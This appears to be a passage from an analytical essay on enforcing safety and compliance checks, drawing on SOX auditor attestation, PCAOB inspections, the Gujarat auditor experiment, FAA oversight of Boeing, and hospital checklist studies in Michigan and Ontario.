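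Keeping quiet also seems to have been the safer choice for managers. Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, later studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015) reports that only 134 of them had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand. According to a press release from the American Accounting Association, the companies that had disclosed were more likely to face penalties. A company that has admitted to weak controls cannot easily claim later that it did not know about them. The companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems, which would have brought more penalties anyway. Even so, managers who expect to be punished for disclosing weaknesses have a reason not to look very hard for them.

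### What the exemption saves and costs

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the effects of exempting companies from an auditor's opinion on their controls. They could not observe hidden weaknesses, so they identified exempt companies that they suspected of wrongly calling their controls effective, then tracked those companies' later earnings and share returns. According to FreeWritings.law's summary of the result, *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018), about 9.3% of exempt companies that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and attestation lowers this to 5.8%. On these figures, an auditor's opinion prevents a little over a third of the wrong reports.

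Ge and her colleagues compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated that the exemption saved $388 million from 2007 to 2014. They weighed this against $719 million of lower operating performance at companies that did not fix their weaknesses. They also estimated that a $935 million fall in share values was delayed because investors had not heard about the weaknesses. These two costs should not be added together, because the shares would have fallen anyway, and the delay hurt people who bought at the inflated price but helped those who sold.

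That leaves $719 million against $388 million, a gap that may overstate the case for attestation. A badly run company may have both weak controls and falling profits without one causing the other. The $388 million also covers only audit fees, not the considerable time that companies' own staff spend preparing for the auditor.

Those internal costs may be large. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies with a public float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. They estimated that attestation raised audit fees by 50% and general overheads by 25%. GAO more recently found a smaller increase in fees. In its sample of 96 companies, the median audit bill rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. That sample was not limited to companies near the $75 million line, and the same extra work raises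 a bigger company's bill by a smaller percentage.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the same threshold to study the early years, when small companies could put off complying with any of the rules on controls. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, but compliance was costly and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Investors may have changed their minds later. *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance*, a study of small companies' share prices from 2006 to 2011, found that prices fell on the 2009 announcement that the smallest companies would be permanently exempt. Most of the loss fell on companies that had not volunteered for an attestation. The results may differ because the rules for auditors became less demanding in 2007, so attestation was cheaper by the time the exemption was announced.

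The strongest evidence against attestation is that nobody has clearly shown that it makes small companies' accounts more accurate. McCallen and her colleagues found no improvement in restatements or in another common measure of accounting quality. When companies with an attestation disclosed a weakness, the disclosure gave investors no better warning of later restatements. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2019, last revised 2024), McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues went on to study the companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 and found no decline in the quality of their reporting.

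Managers' own assessments may bring part of the benefit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* reports that once managers at small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion had to assess controls, the risk of serious misstatements fell more there than at somewhat larger companies that also needed the opinion. The exempt companies were starting from nothing, so they had more room to improve. Their duty to assess was also a legal one, backed by the SEC, so the result doesn't show that companies keep up checks nobody outside requires.

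There is reasonable evidence that attestation makes small companies' reports about their controls more truthful, but only weak evidence that it prevents errors in their accounts. We can't infer much about large companies from either result, because the best comparisons use firms near the $75 million threshold.

### The 2026 proposal

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would widen the exemption for the first time since 2020. A company would need an attestation only if it had at least $2 billion of public float in two consecutive years and had been filing reports for five years. SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that the companies still covered would hold 93.5% of the market's total public float. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

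The SEC's main reason is that the cost of being a public company discourages firms from listing. The number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC's proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), concedes that attestation makes managers' reports more reliable and can uncover weaknesses that managers missed or played down.

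Georgiev counts about 1,600 companies that would no longer need an attestation, 58% of those that now get one. Some are very large. GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker spun off from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and would be exempt because it has been filing on its own for less than five years. Cost is a weak argument for exempting a company of that size, which already has the systems and the auditor.

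### Who checks the auditors

An auditor has its own financial reasons to overlook a skipped check. Suppose a client is worth *V* in future fees, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing that client by *d*. If the auditor signs a false report instead, someone will discover it with probability *b*, which would cost the auditor *L*. An auditor who cares only about money will sign the false report if *dV* > *bL*. For example, if the client is worth $200,000, a damaging report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, and discovery would cost $1 million, the auditor is better off reporting honestly only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

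Before 2002, American auditors mostly reviewed one another. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision, to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and discipline them. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits 100 or more listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In the formula, the board raises *b* and *L*.

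DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms gave more clients adverse opinions, which state that the controls do not work, after inspectors identified more deficiencies in the firms' work on controls. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, so auditors seem to have become better at finding real problems rather than merely trying to look strict. Their fees also rose, which suggests that they were doing more work.

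Companies' effort on controls apparently depended on how closely regulators were watching the auditor. The number of adverse opinions on controls rose for six years after 2010, and Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures A Seventeen Year Review* attributes the rise partly to oversight by the board and other regulators. The extra overheads that McCallen and her colleagues linked to attestation shrank in 2009 and 2010, when regulators worried that companies were giving less attention to their controls. The overheads returned to their earlier level in 2011, after regulators began to press auditors harder.

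*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) comes closer to comparing auditors that have an enforcer with auditors that do not. Many foreign companies that list their shares in the United States use auditors in their home countries. Some governments let PCAOB inspectors in, while others, including China's for many years, kept them out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might not survive than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may well differ from those that refuse, but Lamoreaux found no such gap between the two groups of auditors before the inspections began, so the inspections are a more likely cause than an older difference between the countries.

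### The board since 2025

The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the board as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board has also proposed rescinding a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

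The largest audit firms' results improved greatly during the same period. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four biggest firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, discusses these figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) and calculates that the four firms' 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued.

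The firms had been improving, and some of the drop is probably real. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC also removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in a confidential process, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The companies' own audit committees could resolve part of the question by asking their auditor what the draft said, which they are free to do.

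Tsebelis's inspection game allows for either explanation, because an enforcer whose superiors value findings less will produce fewer of them. We can't tell from the deficiency rate whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. Restatements over the next few years will be more informative. If they reveal as many errors in the audits that passed in 2025 as in those from 2022, the inspectors' standards will have changed more than the auditors' work.

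### The Gujarat experiment

Inspecting auditors still leaves the client free to choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of also changing that arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, much as listed companies do.

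The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the auditor's position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold payment.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
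- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the reported readings matched the engineers' own.

The other plants kept hiring auditors as before. Engineers repeated some measurements at plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare the reported figures with true ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as they would be if auditors had chosen numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

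The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. Truthful audits will change little if nobody acts on them, and here the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

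The researchers chose the plants by lot, so chance is unlikely to explain these results. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

Every plant in the reformed group got all of the changes, so nobody can say which of them caused the improvement. In the auditor's formula, random assignment and central payment reduce *d* to almost nothing, because an auditor the plant did not choose cannot lose the plant's business by displeasing it. The repeat measurements raise *b*. Either change might have been enough alone, or each might have needed the other. An auditor with no client to please might still invent readings to avoid visiting the plant, and rechecks without random assignment might catch only the clumsier inventions. The effect of linking pay to accuracy in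 the second year is also hard to isolate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that someone would check their figures.

Researchers would need at least four groups of plants to separate the effects: one with random assignment and central payment, one with rechecks, one with both and one with neither. The results would matter in practice because a regulator can add rechecks to an existing system fairly easily, but usually needs a change in the law to take away a company's right to choose its auditor. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015 without waiting for such evidence.

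It is also unclear how far the result applies to financial auditors. The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities that another engineer could remeasure the same week, whereas an opinion on a company's controls involves much more judgement. Hardly anyone had checked the Gujarat auditors' work before the experiment, but US audit firms already face PCAOB oversight and the threat of lawsuits, so random assignment would probably improve their reports less.

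### Delegation in aircraft certification

The FAA delegates checks of new designs, as well as finished aircraft, to manufacturers' employees. Before an airline can fly a new type, the design must be found to meet the agency's safety standards, and the manufacturer's engineers make many of these findings. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 employees in the unit that did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

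The main arguments for delegation are the volume of work and the expertise it requires. GAO reported in 2004 that people outside the FAA, acting on its behalf, did more than 90% of its certification work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones building it, and a government agency would struggle to hire enough such engineers for every project. Air travel also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, though there were many other reasons for that.

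### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

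MCAS began as a minor feature for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA's engineers never properly reviewed the more powerful version. By November 2016 the agency had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In October 2019 a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment of it was adequate.

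In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The US House transportation committee said in its final report of September 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. To do so, they would have had to act against the interests of the company that paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

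Some of the failures had causes other than delegation. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. The FAA group they misled decided how much training airline pilots would need, and it had not delegated that decision. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable. With far more staff, the FAA could still have been deceived, and its managers could still have overruled its engineers.

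So the case shows how delegation can keep a regulator from learning what it needs to know, but not that delegated findings are generally worse. Showing that would require comparing many of them with the FAA's own findings.

### Changes since the crashes

Congress kept delegation but limited it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can take control of the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who will act on its behalf and give those employees an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees can face fines.

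These rules address several of the failures in the MCAS case, but the manufacturer still nominates and pays the people who make the findings. An expert panel requested by Congress examined Boeing's arrangements and reported in February 2024, shortly after the door plug blowout. Boeing had reorganised the unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that the company could still retaliate against members of the unit by cutting their pay or ranking them higher for layoffs. The FAA later alleged that, in the same period, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX.

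A regulator could keep delegating and still use rechecks like those in Gujarat, by picking some of the manufacturer's findings at random and repeating the checks itself. The FAA and Boeing came close to this before July 2026, when they certified aircraft in alternating weeks, but Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would be comparing. The arrangement also covered only individual aircraft as they left the factory. The mistakes with MCAS came earlier, when engineers approved the design, and the FAA would need its own specialists to repeat that analysis.

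## Releases that cannot go ahead without the check

Inspectors and auditors mostly find a skipped check after the company has released the product. By then the company has saved the cost of the check, and the enforcer still has to prove what happened and impose a penalty. A gate blocks the release until someone completes the check, so the enforcer does not have to find skipped checks afterward.

In the earlier example, an enforcer that caught 10% of skipped checks needed a penalty of more than $15 million to make a $2 million check worth doing. A gate that never fails needs no penalty, because the company cannot sell the product without doing the check. It will do the check whenever releasing the product is worth more than the check costs. Real gates sometimes fail, and how they fail depends on whether a mechanism, a person's signature or an outside authority holds back the product.

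### The interlock on the Gulfstream G-IV

The pilots of the G-IV jet that crashed at Bedford habitually skipped the control check, but a physical interlock should have kept them from taking off with the gust lock on. Stops beneath the cockpit pedestal should have blocked the throttle levers after about six degrees of travel. The NTSB concluded that the jet could not then have gained significant speed, which would most likely have prevented the accident. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved three to four times the intended distance.

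US rules require a gust lock either to release itself when the pilot moves the controls or to limit the aircraft's operation so that the pilot gets an "unmistakable warning" at the start of takeoff. Gulfstream had adapted the interlock from earlier models and changed its geometry. To show that the new version met the rule, the company reviewed three engineering drawings, a method the FAA had approved. Nobody tested the finished mechanism. After the crash, the pedestal's manufacturer calculated that normal variation between parts could let the levers reach 23 degrees.

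The FAA had approved the G-IV in 1987, so the fault went uncorrected for 27 years. Normal flights would rarely have revealed it, because a crew that releases the lock on time never pushes against the interlock.

An untested gate can be worse than none if people rely on it. Suppose crews with no interlock do the control check before 90% of takeoffs, but crews who trust an interlock do it before only 50%. The interlock then has to work more than 80% of the time to be safer than having none. Nobody knows whether the Bedford pilots were relying on theirs. But because the drawings appeared to satisfy the rule, Gulfstream had no legal reason to fit a lock that released itself.

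A safeguard that only partly blocks an action can also confuse people. When the throttles stopped short at Bedford, the pilot flying switched on the autothrottle, which moved them a little further, and the jet kept accelerating.

Some G-IV pilots also had a way around the lock. If it stuck after engine start, the approved procedure required them to shut down the engines before releasing it. Instead, they left the engines running and briefly cut hydraulic pressure to the controls to release it. This works on a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft. One of the Bedford pilots apparently tried it at about 150 knots, when freeing the lock would have taken a push of roughly 189 pounds. The NTSB thinks this attempt helped delay the decision to stop.

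Three years after the crash, the FAA (2017) ordered owners to modify the gust lock and add functional tests to their maintenance programmes. US owners had 36 months to fit the new parts, according to the trade publication AIN (2017). Some jets could therefore have flown until 2020 with a gust lock known to be faulty.

### The Qualified Person

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's manufacturing guide for medicines, requires a named individual, called a Qualified Person, to certify each drug batch before the company can put it on the EU market. According to GMP Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person is responsible for ensuring that the batch complies with national law, the terms on which regulators approved the drug, and good manufacturing practice.

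Nobody could personally verify all of that for every batch. The trade summary *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* counts 21 responsibilities for which the Qualified Person may delegate the work and rely on the company's quality systems, provided there is "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A conscientious Qualified Person will audit those systems but could still be deceived by forged laboratory records. A careless one may only confirm that other people have signed, as the inspector at Renton did before signing off the rivet repair.

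The Qualified Person is a paid employee or contractor of the manufacturer, and so is not an outside enforcer. But the EU's medicines directive makes the duty personal. Member states must enforce it through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person while proceedings are under way. Someone who signs for a bad batch risks a career as well as a job, which raises *L* in the auditor's formula, the signer's own loss from a false signature. The Qualified Person also has a good answer to an impatient manager, since only a colleague who is also qualified can lawfully sign instead.

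### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a company's chief executive and finance chief personally liable for knowingly certifying false reports, with prison terms of up to ten years, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. Unlike a Qualified Person, they control the budgets and deadlines that decide whether staff have time to do the checks. They also have more to gain from good results and are further from the work. An executive who never hears about a weak control has not knowingly certified anything false, so the law could give executives a reason not to ask about problems. Congress tried to prevent this by making them also certify that they have evaluated the controls.

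The evidence that certification changes behaviour is mixed. The accounting researchers Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou compared companies' accounts before and after the 2002 reforms and found that reporting had become more cautious. But the reforms also brought new oversight of auditors, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals had frightened many executives, so certification may have contributed little to the change.

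Other results show that many companies are wrong about their controls even when executives have to sign. Executives had to certify the reports of the restating companies that Rice and Weber studied, yet most of those companies had disclosed no material weakness. Ge and her colleagues' figures also suggest that small companies are wrong about their controls less often when an auditor gives an opinion as well. Neither result shows how many companies would have been wrong if no executive had signed.

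The Qualified Person is harder to evaluate because every batch on the EU market needs that person's signature, so there are no unsigned batches there for comparison. Researchers could look for factories that make the same drug for Europe and for countries without such a rule, then retest random batches made for each market. A difference would suggest that the signature matters, unless the factory sent its better batches to Europe.

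### The FAA's hold on Boeing

In aviation the regulator can keep the final decision for itself. It has applied two such measures to Boeing since 2019. One concerned airworthiness certificates, and the other concerned how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build in a month. The FAA (2026) gives the history of the certificates, and Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, traces the production limit up to July 2026:

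| Date | Certificates | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | After the second MAX crash, the FAA starts issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself | |
| 2022 | It does the same for the 787, because of quality problems | |
| January 2024 | | After the door plug blowout, the FAA holds the 737 MAX at 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternate weeks | |
| October 2025 | | The limit rises to 42 |
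| May 2026 | | The FAA backs an increase to 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing again issues all 737 MAX and 787 certificates | |

To get the certificates back, Boeing had to show over eight months that its own staff reached similar findings to the FAA's, and it did so to the agency's satisfaction. But similar findings could mean either that Boeing's staff were as thorough as the government's or that a final inspection reveals little, whoever does it. The door plug failure supports the second explanation. Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines jet in autumn 2023, four years after the FAA had taken over the certificates, so the aircraft passed the government's inspection with four bolts missing. Wall panels already covered the plug by then, and a mandatory check can stop only the faults it is able to find.

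The FAA seems to have drawn a similar lesson. When it announced the alternate weeks, it said the change would free inspectors to watch more of the production process (FAA, 2025). Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, repeated the point when the agency gave back the rest of the work.

### What Boeing had to show to build faster

The production limit restricts how many aircraft Boeing can build, rather than holding back any particular one. In January 2024 the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production, or any new assembly line, until it was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. Boeing then had 90 days to produce a plan. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the plan had to address the findings of the special audit and the expert panel, simplify work instructions, improve training and supplier oversight,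 and explain how Boeing would measure progress. Senior FAA officials met with the company every week to review the figures.

Boeing and the FAA also agreed on six quality indicators, which they monitored monthly, according to the consultancy AirInsight. Boeing had to keep them at acceptable levels for a set number of months before each production increase. A final "capstone" review preceded the move to 47. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg called all the indicators "very positive".

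This arrangement gives Boeing a much stronger incentive than the $3.1 million fine did. Going from 38 aircraft a month to 47 means 108 more a year, and a single 737 MAX sells for many times the fine. Tying production to quality also gives managers who want to build faster a reason to want fewer defects. But staff have an equally strong reason to make the indicators look good, so the FAA would need to check the underlying work as well as the monthly figures.

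In September 2026 Ortberg said that 737 MAX production had not yet stabilised at 47 a month because Boeing could not build wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. By then the factory limited production more than the regulator did. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing intends to go to 52 next, and for that it needs a new assembly line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate by 23 November. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

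### What a gate costs

A required check delays good products along with faulty ones. If 1% of products have a fault, the check holds up 99 good ones for every faulty one it stops. That delay matters little when the check takes a minute, but a lot when it takes months.

A required approval can hold up a release for years. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, the shortest version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, and airlines that had ordered it had to wait. Some of that time was spent correcting the aircraft rather than waiting for an official, because the agency had required testing, design changes and further analysis.

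The authority can also become a bottleneck. An inspector who is examining finished aircraft cannot watch the assembly line, and a company that is ready may have to wait for inspectors who are busy elsewhere. In American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing's Production Rate*, Bedford concedes that the review of the increase to 42 might not be as fast as Boeing would like, but says the agency was moving as fast as it reasonably could. A government shutdown began that October, just as the decision was due. FAA inspectors at Boeing's plants kept working, according to Fortune (2025), but an authority that sent its inspectors home would hold up sound aircraft as well as defective ones.

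Delay creates pressure for exceptions. In December 2022 Congress lifted a deadline that would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit alerts on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and required other safety improvements instead. Boeing also asked the FAA to temporarily exempt the MAX 7 from rules that its engine anti-icing system did not meet. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door plug blowout, when the political climate had changed but the engineering case was much the same.

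### When waivers become routine

A company that expects a waiver has less reason to do the check. Suppose it asks to skip the check and the authority grants the request with probability *w*. If the authority refuses, the company has to do the check anyway and loses *D* from the extra delay. Doing the check straight away is cheaper only if *c* < *pH* + *D*(1 − *w*)/*w*. In the running example, with *D* at $1 million, the company will do the check if the authority grants fewer than 40% of requests. Above that rate, asking for a waiver every time is cheaper.

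In the summer of 1985, after finding serious damage to an O-ring, NASA officials imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until engineers had dealt with the problem. The Rogers Commission found that officials then waived the constraint for every later flight, including the one on which Challenger was lost. Each safe return made the next waiver easier to sign. The constraint formally remained in place throughout, but the people responsible for keeping to the launch schedule could waive it.

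Some exceptions do much less damage because they don't leave the decision to a manager with a deadline. The US rule for short-lived radioactive drugs sets out in advance which products may skip the wait, and why. In Europe, a Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from the approved process only if the product still meets its specifications and someone has investigated the cause.

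Boeing's new rule for the 737 line is harder to judge, because Boeing decides for itself when an aircraft may move on with critical work unfinished. The FAA could learn a lot by counting how many aircraft move under this exception and how often Boeing's own reviewers refuse to let one move.

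## Checks that last without an outside enforcer, and mandates that fail

Some organisations keep up their checks for years without a regulator forcing them to, while others carry out government-mandated checks only superficially. Hospitals provide well-documented examples of both, because researchers can count infections and deaths as well as completed forms.

### Infections in Michigan

Intensive care patients often need a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that get in with it can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. Five precautions reduce the risk: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needs. The first four apply when a doctor inserts the catheter, so a checklist of them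 works as a release check.

In October 2003 Michigan's hospital association and researchers from Johns Hopkins University invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join a safety programme. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, analysed 103 units, which had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months. After adjusting for hospital size and type, they estimated that the infection rate was 66% lower after 16 to 18 months.

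The checklist was only part of the programme. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work and train colleagues. Staff put the supplies for an insertion on one cart, and the researchers wrote to chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Teams received their infection numbers every month. In non-emergencies, staff stopped a colleague who was not following the steps. Infection Control Today describes this as encouraging nurses to speak up, which is unusual where doctors traditionally outrank them.

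The improvement lasted. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed 90 of the units for another 18 months, after the original federal funding had ended, and found no significant change in the infection rate. Thirteen units had left because they did not want to pay the hospital association's fee, but their infection rates had been similar to the others'. Rates in the wider programme were still low in 2013. Hand-washing under electronic monitoring, by contrast, slowly declined even while the monitoring continued.

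### How much the programme achieved

A study that compares the same hospitals before and after a change cannot easily separate the effect of that change from the effects of other events in the same period. The Michigan study had no comparison group. The researchers considered random assignment impractical because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. In addition, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, though the results were similar among units with complete data.

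Infections were also falling outside Michigan. *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) reports that the number of US intensive care patients with a central-line infection fell by 63% between 2001 and 2009. Some of that fall may be due to the Michigan programme, which spread to 45 states. England tried to copy the programme, but infections fell about as fast in units that had not yet joined as in those that had, according to PSNet's *Explaining Matching Michigan*. Staff saw the English version as a regulator's project imposed from above, and only one of the 19 participating units that researchers studied closely had transformed its practices.

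Better-controlled studies suggest that the original programme did help. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals assigned to the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others nearby, in which deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, although deaths within 30 days did not.

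The Michigan programme is the strongest evidence in this section against the claim that organisations without an outside enforcer tend to skip their checks, but it does not refute it. Nobody watched the insertions, so the units may have cut infections while skipping some steps. The units also faced some outside pressure, because a large insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, paid hospitals a bonus, at first for submitting their infection data and later for meeting targets. The researchers do not know how much the bonus mattered. Dixon-Woods (2011), an analysis of why the programme worked, credits the use of infection data as a "disciplinary force" and some "hard edges" alongside the persuasion.

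Voluntary programmes can also look better than they are if the least committed participants leave. In Portugal, a similar project against hospital infections began with 22 teams reporting on bloodstream infections. *A National Collaborative Project to Decrease Healthcare-Associated Infections in Intensive Care Units* reports that the teams that finished cut these infections by 66%, but no more than half of the teams completed the project. The Michigan project kept 87% of its units, so dropouts are much less likely to explain its results.

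### The eight-hospital surgical study

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges afterwards so that none are left inside the patient.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study covered 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. A local investigator led the project at each hospital, and the hospital's management had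 to support it.

Unlike the Michigan researchers, Haynes and colleagues tracked whether staff took each of six precautions, including giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff took all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but staff still missed at least one precaution for more than four in ten patients, even though the study had committed leaders and full-time data collectors.

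The figures for individual hospitals make the result harder to explain. At one hospital, staff took all six precautions for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped there in other ways, such as by getting surgeons and nurses to talk to each other. But people also tend to work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

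The study took less than a year and began measuring results in the first week of checklist use. It therefore shows that motivated hospitals can adopt a check quickly, but not that they will keep using it.

### Ontario's mandate

In July 2010 the health ministry of Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and published the results. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months afterwards, more than 200,000 operations in total.

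| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths afterwards | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications afterwards | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Patients who had all six precautions afterwards | 57% | Not measured |
| Use that hospitals reported | Not applicable | 98% or more after June 2010 |

The two studies counted deaths and complications somewhat differently and covered different kinds of surgery, so the levels are not directly comparable and the changes are more informative. In Ontario, neither deaths nor complications fell by a statistically significant amount, even though hospitals reported almost always using the checklist.

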